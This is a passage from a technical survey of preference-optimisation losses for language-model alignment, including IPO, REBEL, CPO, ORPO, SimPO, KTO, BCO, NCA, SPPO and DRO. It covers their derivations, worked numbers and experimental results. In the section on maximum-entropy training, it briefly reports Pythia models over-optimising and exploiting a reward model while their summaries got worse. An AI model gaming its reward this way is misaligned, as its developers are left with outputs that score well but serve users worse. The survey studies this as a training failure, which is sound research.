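Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, connect these losses to an old problem in statistics. Predicting which of two responses wins is binary classification. Ideally one would minimise the number of wrong predictions, but that count changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient. Statisticians replace it with a convex function f that slopes downwards at zero, and any such function gives a preference loss f(βh):

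- The logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−βh)), is DPO.
- The squared loss, (βh − 1)², is IPO on a different scale.
- The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βh), is sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), in a later version that compares the policy with a reference model.

The exponential loss from the AdaBoost algorithm would also qualify, and gives a method that nobody had proposed for language models. Z(x) cancels for every choice of f, since f is applied only to a difference. Tang and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest loss is always the KL-penalised optimum for the reward function that minimises the same f on reward differences. The choice of f therefore determines this reward. For the squared loss it is the average win probability g, and for the logistic loss it is the Bradley-Terry reward if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

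The losses differ most in how they treat pairs that the policy already gets right. The next table gives the slope of each loss with its sign reversed, so training widens the margin where the number is positive and narrows it where the number is negative.

| Margin βh | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.73 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
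| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | −6 |

The hinge loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches 1, while the squared loss reduces margins above 1 back towards 1. The drawback is that the squared loss corrects a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 4 more strongly than a wrongly ranked pair with a margin of −1.

Tang and colleagues found experimentally that the losses gave similar trade-offs between quality and distance from the reference, although the best β differed for each loss. On summarisation, the losses also performed similarly once they had tuned β. They stress that none of these losses imposes the KL penalty itself, because the losses restrain the policy on responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence is an average over responses that the policy would produce.

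IPO settings depend on how a paper writes the loss. *RainbowPO* (2024) uses (βh − 1/2)², which has the same minimum as the original (h − 1/(2β))² but β² times the gradient, so learning rates do not carry over between the two. Tang and colleagues set the target at 1/β, twice the original value, so their β = 0.2 corresponds to β = 0.1 in the original.

### REBEL: regression on known rewards

A preference label records which response won but not by how much. REBEL needs a reward function that gives each response a number, such as a trained reward model or an automatic metric. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from the same optimal-policy formula as DPO, but use the current policy π_t as the reference and write 1/η for β:

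r(x,y) = (1/η)(log[π_{t+1}(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] + log Z(x)).

The left side is known, so one could train the policy by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, were it not for log Z(x). With two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, the term drops out and leaves the REBEL loss:

[(1/η)(log[π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − log[π_θ(y′|x)/π_t(y′|x)]) − (r(x,y) − r(x,y′))]².

In each round of REBEL, the developer draws one response per prompt from the current policy and a second from either that policy or a fixed dataset, scores both, fits the regression and uses the resulting policy for the next round. REBEL and IPO both use a squared error. REBEL's target is the measured reward difference, which is zero for two equally good responses, whereas IPO's target is the same for every labelled pair.

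An exact fit gives the KL-penalised optimum for that round. In the three-response example with η = 1, one exact round raises B's probability from 0.3 to 0.587, and a second raises it to 0.808, which is the optimum for β = 0.5 with the original reference. T exact rounds give the same result as one round with β = 1/(Tη). Drift from the starting model therefore depends on the number of rounds as much as on η, unless the reward includes a separate penalty.

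Gao and colleagues present REBEL mainly as a simpler alternative to PPO. PPO keeps four models in memory (policy, reference, reward model and a critic that estimates future reward), and REBEL needs no critic. They also prove that natural policy gradient, a classical reinforcement learning method, is an approximate version of REBEL. On Reddit summarisation with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, REBEL did better than both PPO and DPO. The comparison with DPO partly reflects a difference in data, because REBEL can score new responses during training. But REBEL trains the policy to match the size of every reward difference, so errors in the reward model carry over directly.

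### CPO: a uniform reference and a likelihood term

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) dropped the reference model in *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO), a paper on machine translation. (Constrained preference optimisation, a 2026 method, is also abbreviated CPO.) From here on, ℓ_w and ℓ_l are the log-probabilities log π_θ(y_w|x) and log π_θ(y_l|x), and n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the two responses.

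If the reference model gives every response the same probability, its two terms in the DPO loss cancel, leaving −log σ(βℓ_w − βℓ_l). Z(x) also cancels, since a uniform distribution is a legitimate reference. In principle this is DPO with a very uninformative reference, one that makes random strings of tokens as likely as fluent text.

Xu and colleagues justify the substitution with a theorem. If the reference is the ideal policy, meaning the one that generates the preferred responses, then the DPO loss is at most the loss with a uniform reference plus a constant. Lowering the uniform-reference loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. However, because the slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in absolute value, a similar bound, with a different constant, holds if the uniform reference is replaced by any fixed reference that gives the responses in the data positive probability.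 The theorem is therefore weak support for choosing the uniform one.

Protection against drift comes from a second term, which rewards the policy for giving the chosen response a high probability:

L_CPO = −log σ(βℓ_w − βℓ_l) − ℓ_w.

Xu and colleagues derive the extra term from a constraint that keeps the policy close to the distribution of preferred responses. The term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, and it can easily outweigh the preference term. For example, suppose a chosen response of 20 tokens has log-probability −30 and a rejected one of 10 tokens has −18. At β = 0.1, both terms push ℓ_w up, but the gradient has magnitude 0.077 from the preference term and 1 from the likelihood term. Averaging the likelihood term over tokens would reduce its gradient to 0.05. The likelihood term also moves the minimum of the loss, so the trained policy is no longer the optimum for the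 reward that the pairs imply.

The likelihood term makes sense if the chosen responses are worth imitating, and Xu and colleagues selected them for quality. For each source sentence, they had a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from their own 13-billion-parameter model, ALMA. They scored all three with two automatic metrics and used the best and worst as the pair. The human translation was often not the best. When the target language was English, ALMA's translation scored higher than the human one in 73% of cases on one of the metrics. They trained only 12 million added parameters on about 22,000 pairs, and the resulting model matched or beat GPT-4 and competition winners on standard test sets. However, the two metrics used to choose the training pairs were also among the three used in the main comparison, which favours a model trained on those pairs.

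Dropping the reference model saves less than it first appears. Xu and colleagues say that DPO doubles memory and processing time, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the memory saved at 70 to 140 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model. In *SimPO* (2024), Meng, Xia and Chen found that their method took about 20% less running time and 10% less peak memory per processor than ordinary DPO with an 8-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that DPO can match the memory figure if the developer runs the reference model separately, which is what happens when the reference log-probabilities are stored in advance.

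### ORPO: an odds ratio inside supervised fine-tuning

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) merges supervised fine-tuning and preference training into one run. It starts with the average log-probability per token, a_w = ℓ_w/n_w for the chosen response and a_l = ℓ_l/n_l for the rejected one. Exponentiating gives a typical per-token probability, q = exp(a), and the odds are q/(1 − q). The loss is

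L_ORPO = −a_w − λ log σ(log[q_w/(1 − q_w)] − log[q_l/(1 − q_l)]),

where λ sets the weight of the preference term. For the pair above, a_w is −1.5 and a_l is −1.8. The values of q are 0.223 and 0.165, the log-odds are −1.248 and −1.619, and their difference is 0.372. The likelihood term is then 1.5 and the preference term 0.524λ.

*Exploring Applications of State Space Models and Advanced Training Techniques* (2024) gives the usual reading of the odds, that a value of k means the model is k times more likely to generate the response than not to. This cannot be literally true here, because the model's actual probability of producing the 20-token response is exp(−30), or about 10⁻¹³. Odds and probabilities are practically equal for numbers that small, so the odds ratio differs from a probability ratio only because ORPO averages over tokens first.

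With averaging, using odds instead of probabilities matters because log-odds change faster than log-probabilities, by a factor of 1/(1 − q), so a smaller change in the policy achieves the same separation. *ORPO* (2024) argues that a probability ratio would suppress the tokens of rejected responses too strongly when the model has not yet adapted to the task. The likelihood term guards against drift, as in CPO. On a test of school mathematics, Meng and colleagues found that almost every preference loss except ORPO lowered scores in at least one of their settings, and they suspect that the likelihood term explains why ORPO did not.

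ORPO's loss does not come from a KL-penalised objective, so Z(x) never arises. 1 − q involves no sum over other responses, so it is not a substitute for Z(x). In principle ORPO can start from a base model without a fine-tuning stage, although Meng and colleagues got better results when they started from a fine-tuned model.

### SimPO and length averaging

SimPO also uses the average log-probability per token, but without odds and without a likelihood term:

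L_SimPO = −log σ(β a_w − β a_l − γ).

The constant γ is the margin by which the chosen response's score should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues used β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.3 and 1.6. These values of β are not comparable with DPO's because SimPO divides β by the response length, so a β of 2 gives each token in a 200-token response a weight of 0.01.

The pair from the CPO example shows what averaging does.

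| | Tokens | Log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 20 | −30 | −1.5 |
| Rejected | 10 | −18 | −1.8 |
| Difference | | −12 | +0.3 |

The policy gives the rejected response a much higher total log-probability than the chosen one, so CPO's preference loss at β = 0.1 is 1.463. The chosen response already has the higher average log-probability per token. With β = 2 and γ = 1, SimPO's scaled difference minus the margin is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, which gives a loss of 0.913. The difference between the averages would have to reach 0.5 to meet the margin. Training would still favour a larger difference after that, because SimPO's margin only shifts the logistic curve and the loss keeps falling. IPO's loss, by contrast, reaches its minimum at the target and rises beyond it.

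Without averaging, longer responses tend to have lower total log-probabilities, so training on pairs where the chosen response is longer inflates the probability the policy gives to long texts. In one setting with the Mistral 7B model, Meng and colleagues found that removing the averaging lowered the win rate on a chat benchmark from 21.5% to 11.9% and led the model to produce long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero instead lowered the win rate to 16.8%. They also found that the rank correlation between a response's average log-probability and its length was 0.82 without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. DPO's correlation is between the other two because its reference model also tends to give long responses lower total log-probabilities, and subtracting these removes part of the effect of length.

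Meng and colleagues also justify the average by saying that it approximates the quantity that guides generation. After DPO training, the policy gave the rejected response the higher average in almost half of the pairs that DPO's own reward ranked correctly. This is a useful fact about DPO, but the argument is loose, because ordinary sampling picks one token at a time and never compares the averages of finished responses. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, also find SimPO's rationale insufficiently explained. They start from CPO's uniform reference and replace the total with the average, but they justify this by the same appeal to generation.

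### SimPO as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

In DPO, the policy that fits the labels is also the optimal policy for the reward it implies. SimPO does not have this property, because its score is not the log-probability of a normalised distribution. In the example, exp(a) is 0.223 and 0.165 for the two responses, while their real probabilities are around 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻⁸. Summed over all possible responses, exp(a) would come to far more than one. Dividing by that sum would give a normalised distribution, but a different one from the policy that generates text.

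*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) gives another theoretical basis for SimPO. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for being unpredictable and has no reference model. Its objective is the average reward plus α times the entropy, which is the average of −log π(y|x). The optimal policy is exp(r(x,y)/α)/Z(x), so Z(x) cancels in the difference between two rewards, leaving α(log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)). The resulting loss is the CPO loss without its likelihood term. The two match because a KL penalty towards a uniform reference equals an entropy bonus up to a constant.

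Çağatan and Akgün say plainly that length averaging and γ do not follow from this derivation and that SimPO adds them for practical reasons. Length averaging has a better justification than they give it. Suppose the objective itself divides each response's log-probability by its length, so that the policy maximises the average of r(x,y) − (β/n) log π(y|x), with n the number of tokens in y. Setting the derivative to zero gives

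r(x,y) = (β/n) log π(y|x) + β/n + c(x).

Here c(x) is the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to one. It acts as the normalising term and cancels between two responses, leaving SimPO's score difference plus β/n_w − β/n_l. This extra term is −0.1 for the pair above at β = 2 and much closer to zero for responses of ordinary length, so SimPO without γ is nearly exact for an entropy bonus weighted by length. This derivation does not explain the margin γ, and the optimum is still not the KL-penalised one.

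This optimum is probably undesirable, because it spreads probability over about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens. With the plain entropy bonus and α = 0.1, a single response would need a reward 108 higher than all the others to get half the probability. Offline training stays far from such an optimum because it starts from a fine-tuned model and adjusts it on a fixed set of sensible texts.

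Online training has no such protection. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries with the length-weighted entropy bonus, sampling new responses throughout. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models of all three sizes quickly over-optimised, exploiting the reward model while their summaries got worse. At 10⁻⁷, the models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably, but the 1-billion-parameter model did about as well without the entropy bonus. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point, even at 5 × 10⁻⁸, although a KL penalty kept it stable at 10⁻⁶.

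Their explanation is that a KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference, pulling it back, while an entropy bonus grows as the policy makes its own responses less likely. Reversing the sign of the bonus fixed the problem in the smallest model at 10⁻⁶ but not in the 2.8-billion-parameter one, so entropy cannot fully explain it. Each configuration ran only once, so the odd result for the middle size may be partly due to chance.

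SimPO may work offline because its constant γ partly replaces the reference model. DPO subtracts β log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] from the policy's own margin, while SimPO subtracts γ. In a DPO run with the smallest Pythia model, the batch average of this log-ratio stayed within a narrow range. But a batch average hides the differences between individual pairs, which a constant cannot reproduce.

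Meng and colleagues found that models trained with SimPO stayed reasonably close to their starting models in practice, which they attribute to low learning rates, varied data and the robustness of language models. They concede that a policy could still reach a low loss while its text degenerates. A SimPO run therefore needs a direct check on KL divergence from the starting model, even though this divergence is not part of the loss.

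### What speaks for each loss

In the table, h_t is the difference in log-ratios measured against REBEL's current policy, Δr is the difference in known rewards, and o = a − log(1 − exp(a)) is ORPO's log-odds.

| Method | Loss for one pair | Reference model | Data needed | Treatment of Z(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | (h − 1/(2β))² | Fixed | Labelled pairs | Cancels |
| REBEL | (h_t/η − Δr)² | Policy from the previous round | Prompts, new responses and a reward function | Cancels in every round |
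| CPO | −log σ(βℓ_w − βℓ_l) − ℓ_w | None (implicitly uniform) | Labelled pairs with chosen responses worth imitating | Cancels, but the likelihood term moves the optimum |
| ORPO | −a_w − λ log σ(o_w − o_l) | None | As for CPO; can start from a base model | Never arises |
| SimPO | −log σ(βa_w − βa_l − γ) | None | Labelled pairs | Absent; no link to the KL-penalised optimum |

IPO is worth trying when each pair has one label and DPO's margins keep growing long after the model has stopped improving. It has not been shown to beat DPO with a well-chosen β and early stopping, since the tuned losses performed similarly in Tang and colleagues' experiments. REBEL suits a developer who already has a good reward model and the compute to generate new responses, because it uses information that labels don't record.

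CPO and ORPO depend on the quality of the chosen responses because their likelihood term trains the model to imitate them. This prevents drift, and the model also learns something useful if the responses come from a stronger model or careful selection. But if the chosen response is only the better of two poor ones, the model learns to write poorly. ORPO also has the advantage of replacing two training stages with one.

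SimPO has the best published results of the five on chat benchmarks, though its own developers reported most of them. It is a sensible choice for offline training on pairs whose responses differ a lot in length, provided there is time to tune β, γ and the learning rate together. Saving memory is a poor reason on its own to choose it. DPO can also use length averaging while keeping its reference model, as *Olmo 3* does.

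## Training on single responses: KTO, BCO, NCA, SPPO and DRO

The pairwise losses all subtract one response's score from another's, which cancels the normalising term Z(x). But much feedback covers only a single response, such as when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a chatbot's answer, or a grader scores it out of 10. These labels cost less to collect and are more plentiful than comparisons, but training on them brings Z(x) back. Five methods from 2024 each deal with it differently.

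### Why the term returns

For a single response, the formula for the reward becomes

β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − β log Z(x).

The left side is the implicit reward of the optimal policy, so a loss that fits implicit rewards to scores must first subtract β log Z(x) from each score. In the three-response example, where β = 1, subtracting log Z = 1.329 turns rewards of 1, 2 and 0 into implicit rewards of −0.329, 0.671 and −1.329. Without the subtraction, A, B and C would need probabilities of 1.359, 2.217 and 0.200, which add up to 3.776 rather than 1.

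A response should gain probability only if its reward exceeds β log Z(x), a kind of average reward for the prompt that gives extra weight to high rewards. Leaving this term out can reverse the direction of training. A's reward is positive, but its probability should fall from 0.5 to 0.360 because B is better. Someone who sees only A and likes it cannot indicate that its probability should fall.

This threshold is high for an easy prompt, where most of what the reference model writes is good, and low for a hard one. Using the same threshold for all prompts would require raising the probability of nearly every response to an easy prompt, which is impossible because the probabilities of all responses to a prompt add to one.

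### KTO: a reference point from the batch

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, takes its threshold from psychology. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. With r̂ for the implicit reward of the current policy, the loss for one response is

λ_D [1 − σ(r̂(x,y) − βz₀)] if the label is good,

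λ_U [1 − σ(βz₀ − r̂(x,y))] if the label is bad.

The developer can set the weights λ_D and λ_U to make good and bad examples count by different amounts. The reference point z₀ is in theory the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model for that prompt, and training treats it as a constant.

The cancellation of Z(x) justifies this choice better than the psychology does. For the optimal policy, β times the KL divergence equals the policy's average reward minus β log Z(x). Subtracting this product from the implicit reward therefore cancels Z(x) and leaves the response's reward minus the average reward. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.205 and the average reward is 1.534, so the scores become −0.534, 0.466 and −1.534. An exact KL divergence would centre the scores for each prompt without estimating or bounding Z(x).

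Computing the KL divergence would require sampling from the policy throughout training, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a batch with the response to the next prompt, average the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. They avoid the matching responses because those are often in the dataset because they are unusually good or bad. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased. It is also crude, since the KL divergence is an average over text the policy would write, and the policy would hardly ever answer a cooking question with Python code from the next example. KTO uses one value for the whole batch, so differences in Z(x) between prompts stay in the scores. Its centring is right only if the KL divergence is about the same for every prompt and the mismatched average equals it.

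The reference point also determines which examples the model learns from. The gradient has weight σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), where u = r̂ − βz₀. This weight is 0.25 at u = 0 but only 0.018 at u = 4 or −4. DPO gives the most weight to the pairs the model gets most wrong, while KTO nearly ignores examples that the model gets very wrong. This helps if those examples are mislabelled, but hurts if they are correctly labelled and difficult.

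KTO also has no natural stopping point. If a share p of users approve of a response and the two weights are equal, the average loss is p + (1 − 2p)σ(u), which keeps falling as u grows whenever p exceeds one half. The loss therefore pushes the policy in the same direction whether 51% or 99% of users approve, though more strongly at 99%. Ethayarajh and colleagues present a related result as an advantage of KTO. When annotators disagree about a pair, KTO's updates favour the majority's choice, while DPO's optimum may still give the minority's choice the higher probability. But this compares KTO's updates with DPO's final policy, and DPO's updates also initially favour the majority's choice.

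The KTO experiments first split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples. They used Pythia and Llama models of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared the outputs with the dataset's own responses. KTO did about as well as DPO when both followed supervised fine-tuning. Without it, KTO was significantly better for the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, but the two methods did not differ significantly for Pythia.

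Ethayarajh et al. tested KTO on unbalanced labels by discarding up to 90% of the good responses from Llama-7B's training data. At 90%, one good response remained for every ten bad ones, so they set λ_D, the weight on good responses, to 13.33 to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO.

*KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* tests unpaired labels by training Mistral-7B with KTO on the OpenAssistant dataset, using only one response per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred this model's outputs to the dataset's responses in 63.1% of comparisons, against 65.2% for KTO with all the responses and 60.0% for DPO. The 90% intervals extend almost four points either way, so this test barely separates the three. Human raters found a larger gap, preferring KTO with all the responses in 72.9% of comparisons and DPO in 62.1%, with 214 comparisons for each.

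Another experiment shows how much the reference point contributes. The starting model was a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Mistral, and the test was school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 |
| KTO | 53.5 |
| KTO with z₀ = 0 | 49.5 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 42.5 |

Removing the reference point lowered the score by 4 points, and removing the flat tails of the loss lowered it by 11. Most of KTO's lead over DPO here therefore came from the shape of its loss rather than its substitute for the normalising term. These results are from 2024, on models that are weak by current standards. KTO is still in use, for example in *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

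### BCO: a shift that narrows the gap to DPO

In Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the policy learns to classify responses as good or bad, with the implicit reward minus a shift δ as the classifier's score. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, use the loss

−log σ(r̂(x,y) − δ) if the label is good,

−w(x) log σ(δ − r̂(x,y)) if the label is bad,

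where w(x) corrects for differences between the prompts in the two groups.

Their justification is a bound. Take a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt, and let a = r̂(x,y_w) − δ and b = δ − r̂(x,y_l). Then

(1 + exp(−a))(1 + exp(−b)) = 1 + exp(−(a+b)) + exp(−a) + exp(−b).

The logarithm of the left side is the classification loss with w(x) = 1. The logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right is the DPO loss, since δ cancels in a + b. The last two terms are positive, so the classification loss is larger than the DPO loss for any shift δ. Their sum is smallest when δ lies halfway between the two implicit rewards.

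Suppose B is the chosen response and C the rejected one, with their optimal implicit rewards of 0.671 and −1.329. The DPO loss is 0.127. The classification loss is 0.648 without a shift and 0.627 with the best shift, −0.329. The shift matters more if the implicit rewards drift. If both fell by 4, the DPO loss would stay at 0.127, but the unshifted classification loss would rise to 3.369. Lowering the shift by 4 as well would keep the classification loss at 0.627.

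Unpaired data has no pairs from which to take a midpoint, so Jung and colleagues average the implicit rewards of all good examples and of all bad examples, and set δ to a running value halfway between the two averages. BCO therefore bounds the DPO loss. The value δ centres the scores but neither bounds nor estimates Z(x), and the centring is correct only if the midpoint between good and bad implicit rewards is the same for every prompt. The bound is also loose, as the gap between 0.627 and 0.127 shows, so reducing the classification loss need not reduce the DPO loss.

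The argument also requires the good and bad examples to come from the same distribution of prompts. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, most thumbs up will be for writing and most thumbs down for code. The weight w(x) is the odds that a prompt came from the thumbs-up group, which Jung and colleagues estimate with logistic regression on the output of a small text-embedding model. The weighting works if the two groups differ only in how often each prompt occurs.

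On paired datasets, where the preferred and rejected responses share prompts, BCO performed about as well as DPO. The more relevant test used three datasets drawn from UltraFeedback, each with responses from a single model, as in a deployed product. A helpfulness score of 5 counted as thumbs up and anything lower as thumbs down. With the 1.6-billion-parameter StableLM as the policy, BCO beat the fine-tuned model on all three datasets, while KTO beat it on only one.

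On the third dataset, the win rate against GPT-3.5's responses was 12.18% for plain classification, 13.75% with the shift, 14.84% with the weights and 16.16% with both. The last figure is from the paper's table, but the text gives it as 25.09%, so the order of these results is more reliable than their size.

### NCA: absorbing the term into the score

Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) trains a model to identify whether a response came from the optimal policy or the reference model, when each is equally likely. The correct probability that it came from the optimal policy is σ(r(x,y)/β − log Z(x)). In *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) train the model to predict the source with a single score s(x,y), so it has to learn −log Z(x) as part of that score. In the example, the best scores are the implicit rewards, −0.329, 0.671 and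 −1.329.

They set s(x,y) = β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] and use a separate temperature α for the rewards. For K responses to a prompt with rewards r₁ to r_K, the loss is

−Σᵢ [qᵢ log σ(sᵢ) + (1/K) log σ(−sᵢ)], with qᵢ = exp(rᵢ/α) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ/α).

The first term raises scores in proportion to the weights q, and the second lowers them all. For a preference pair, with α close to zero, this becomes

−log σ(s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_w) − ½ log σ(−s_l).

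NCA's loss gives the chosen response's score, s_w = β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)), a finite target of log 2 ≈ 0.693. At β = 0.1, a response that reaches this target is 1,024 times as likely as under the reference model. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores, so it can decrease even while both responses become less likely.

Absorbing the normalising term is exact only if the scores are self-normalised, meaning that exp(s) averages to one over responses from the reference model. This always holds at β = 1, because the policy's probabilities add to one. Chen, He and colleagues used β = 0.01 and 0.1, where no policy can produce the ideal scores, so the trained scores are a compromise. In the three-response example, producing the ideal scores at β = 0.1 would require probabilities that add up to about 247.

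The weights q also contain an estimate of Z(x) from the K responses in the dataset. The estimate is reasonable if those responses came from the reference model and K is large. With only A and C in the dataset, it would be 1.859 instead of 3.776. NCA cannot use isolated labels because the weights compare responses to the same prompt. With K = 1, the loss is lowest at s = 0 and the policy never changes.

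Chen, He and colleagues tested NCA on UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, each scored by GPT-4. They used NCA and DPO to train a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. NCA scored 7.52 on the chat benchmark MT-bench and DPO scored 7.34, but DPO was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval, at 90.60% against 90.31%. InfoNCA, a related method that compares all the responses to a prompt at once, did better on both benchmarks.

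People preferred NCA's outputs to DPO's in 59.4% of comparisons. But a version of DPO that paired the best response with each of the other three reached 58.1%, so most of NCA's gain probably came from using more responses. The size of the scores can hardly have mattered, because at the default α of 0.01, a response whose reward is 0.1 higher than another's gets 22,000 times the weight.

The two methods differed most clearly in reasoning. For this test, both were trained with β = 0.1 on pairs from UltraFeedback and from UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics and coding problems.

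| Model and test | Before | DPO | NCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, average of eight tests | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 |
| – SVAMP (word problems) | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 |
| – HumanEval (coding) | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 |
| Mixtral-8×7B, average of eight tests | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |
| – MATH (competition problems) | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| – HumanEval (coding) | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |

Almost three-quarters of NCA's lead on the smaller model comes from two sets of simple word problems, and NCA did worse than DPO on HumanEval. On the larger model, NCA added only 1.6 points to the starting average, so its lead there is mostly due to DPO making the model worse. Chen, He and colleagues suggest that NCA avoids this decline by keeping the chosen response, often a correct solution, from becoming less likely. That is plausible, but they ran DPO with settings from an existing recipe, and gentler settings might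 have done less harm.

### SPPO: a constant

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) trains in rounds. In each round the current policy π_t writes several responses to every prompt, and a preference model estimates P(y), the probability that response y beats a random response from π_t. The ideal next policy is π_t(y|x) exp(ηP(y)) / Z(x), where η plays the role of 1/β. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replace log Z(x) with η/2 and minimise

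[log(π_θ(y|x)/π_t(y|x)) − η(P(y) − ½)]².

A response that wins more than half of its comparisons should gain probability, and one that wins less than half should lose it. REBEL cancels log Z(x) by subtracting the equation for one response from the equation for another. Wu and colleagues prefer a separate target for each response because subtraction doesn't ensure that the better response becomes more likely. Estimating log Z(x) from further samples is also possible, but would take many more calls to the preference model.

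The SPPO paper justifies using η/2 for log Z(x) by assuming that each response in a pair is equally likely to be a certain winner or a certain loser. With many rivals, every win rate then approaches one half and log Z(x) approaches η/2, but there is nothing to learn if every response wins half the time. In general, η/2 is a lower bound on log Z(x), because a policy playing against itself wins half the time on average, and the logarithm of an average exponential is never less than the average exponent.

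The tightness of the bound depends on η. In the three-response example, with Bradley-Terry preferences and the reference model as π_t, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.477, 0.692 and 0.270. At η = 1, log Z is 0.511 and the constant is 0.5. At η = 10, log Z is 5.90 and the constant is 5, so every target is 0.90 too high and no policy can meet them all.

With 60,000 prompts and a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters, SPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 by more than 11 points, to 28.53%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 38.77%. SPPO also outperformed iterative DPO and IPO on several other benchmarks. These results support the method as a whole but do not isolate the effect of the constant.

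*S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that the preference model often gave one response a near-certain win over another with almost the same meaning. SPPO then trained the policy hard on a negligible difference, and its performance could fall in later rounds. S-SPPO moves each win rate towards one half in proportion to the similarity of the responses, and adds a term that keeps the model's internal representations of the two responses apart. With Llama-3-8B, it reached a length-corrected win rate of 47.46% on AlpacaEval 2.0 without the decline in later rounds. Moving the win rates towards one half also brings log Z(x) closer to η/2, though the paper does not present this as a correction to the constant.

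### DRO: learning the term

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) trains a second network, V(x), to supply the missing term. In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) minimise

½ [r(x,y) − V(x) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))]²

over both the policy and V. They prove that the only optimum is the KL-penalised policy together with V(x) = β log Z(x), provided that the data cover every response the reference model could produce. When the loss is zero, the policy equals π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x,y) − V(x))/β), and only one value of V(x) makes these probabilities add to one. Of the five methods, only DRO learns the normalising term as a separate function of the prompt.

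For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of r(x,y) − β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the responses in the data. If these come from the reference model, it is 1.1 in the example before training, which is simply their average reward, and rises to 1.329 at the optimum. Freezing V at a wrong value changes the policy that minimises the loss:

| V | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
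| 0 | 46% | 43% | 11% | 1.320 |
| 1.1 | 40% | 54% | 6% | 1.479 |
| 1.329 | 36% | 59% | 5% | 1.534 |

With V at zero, the policy still gives A a higher probability than the better response B. If all three rewards were 10 higher and V stayed at zero, the policy would stay close to the reference model, with probabilities of about 50%, 32% and 18%. Subtracting the average reward corrects most of the error.

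Richemond and colleagues also bound the error from a wrong V(x), and the bound shrinks as the trained policy approaches the distribution that supplied the responses. When the responses come from the current policy, V(x) only reduces noise in the gradient, so an error in it does not bias the update. SPPO's constant therefore does less harm at the start of a round, when the responses have just been sampled from the current policy, than it would on a fixed dataset.

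The proof does not rule out a failure on the data DRO is meant for. If each prompt has only one response, V can reach zero loss by memorising that response's reward while the policy stays at the reference model. Only similarity between prompts, or a limit on how closely V can fit the data, prevents this.

The main experiment compared DRO with KTO on UltraFeedback, using T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters and Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. DRO won 63.4% of direct comparisons with the smaller model and 57.5% with the larger one. DRO had the advantage of training on the numerical scores, while KTO received only a label for whether each score was above the batch average. But Richemond and colleagues tried three values of β for KTO and kept the best, while they ran DRO at its default of 1. The same prompt could also occur with several responses, so the experiment provides little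 evidence about data with one response per prompt.

In shorter runs with the smaller model, DRO beat the fine-tuned starting model in 76.6% of comparisons. Sharing a single value of V across a whole batch, a change that bears directly on the normalising term, lowered this to 72.1%. KTO's best result against the same starting model was 67.5%, so a separate value for each prompt explains only part of DRO's lead over KTO. Using one network for both the policy and V lowered DRO's win rate to below 58%, so the method needs a second network and the memory for it. QRPO, a later method, instead transforms the rewards so that Z(x) is known in advance. Some online methods train partition networks much like V.

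### Choosing a method and checking its stand-in

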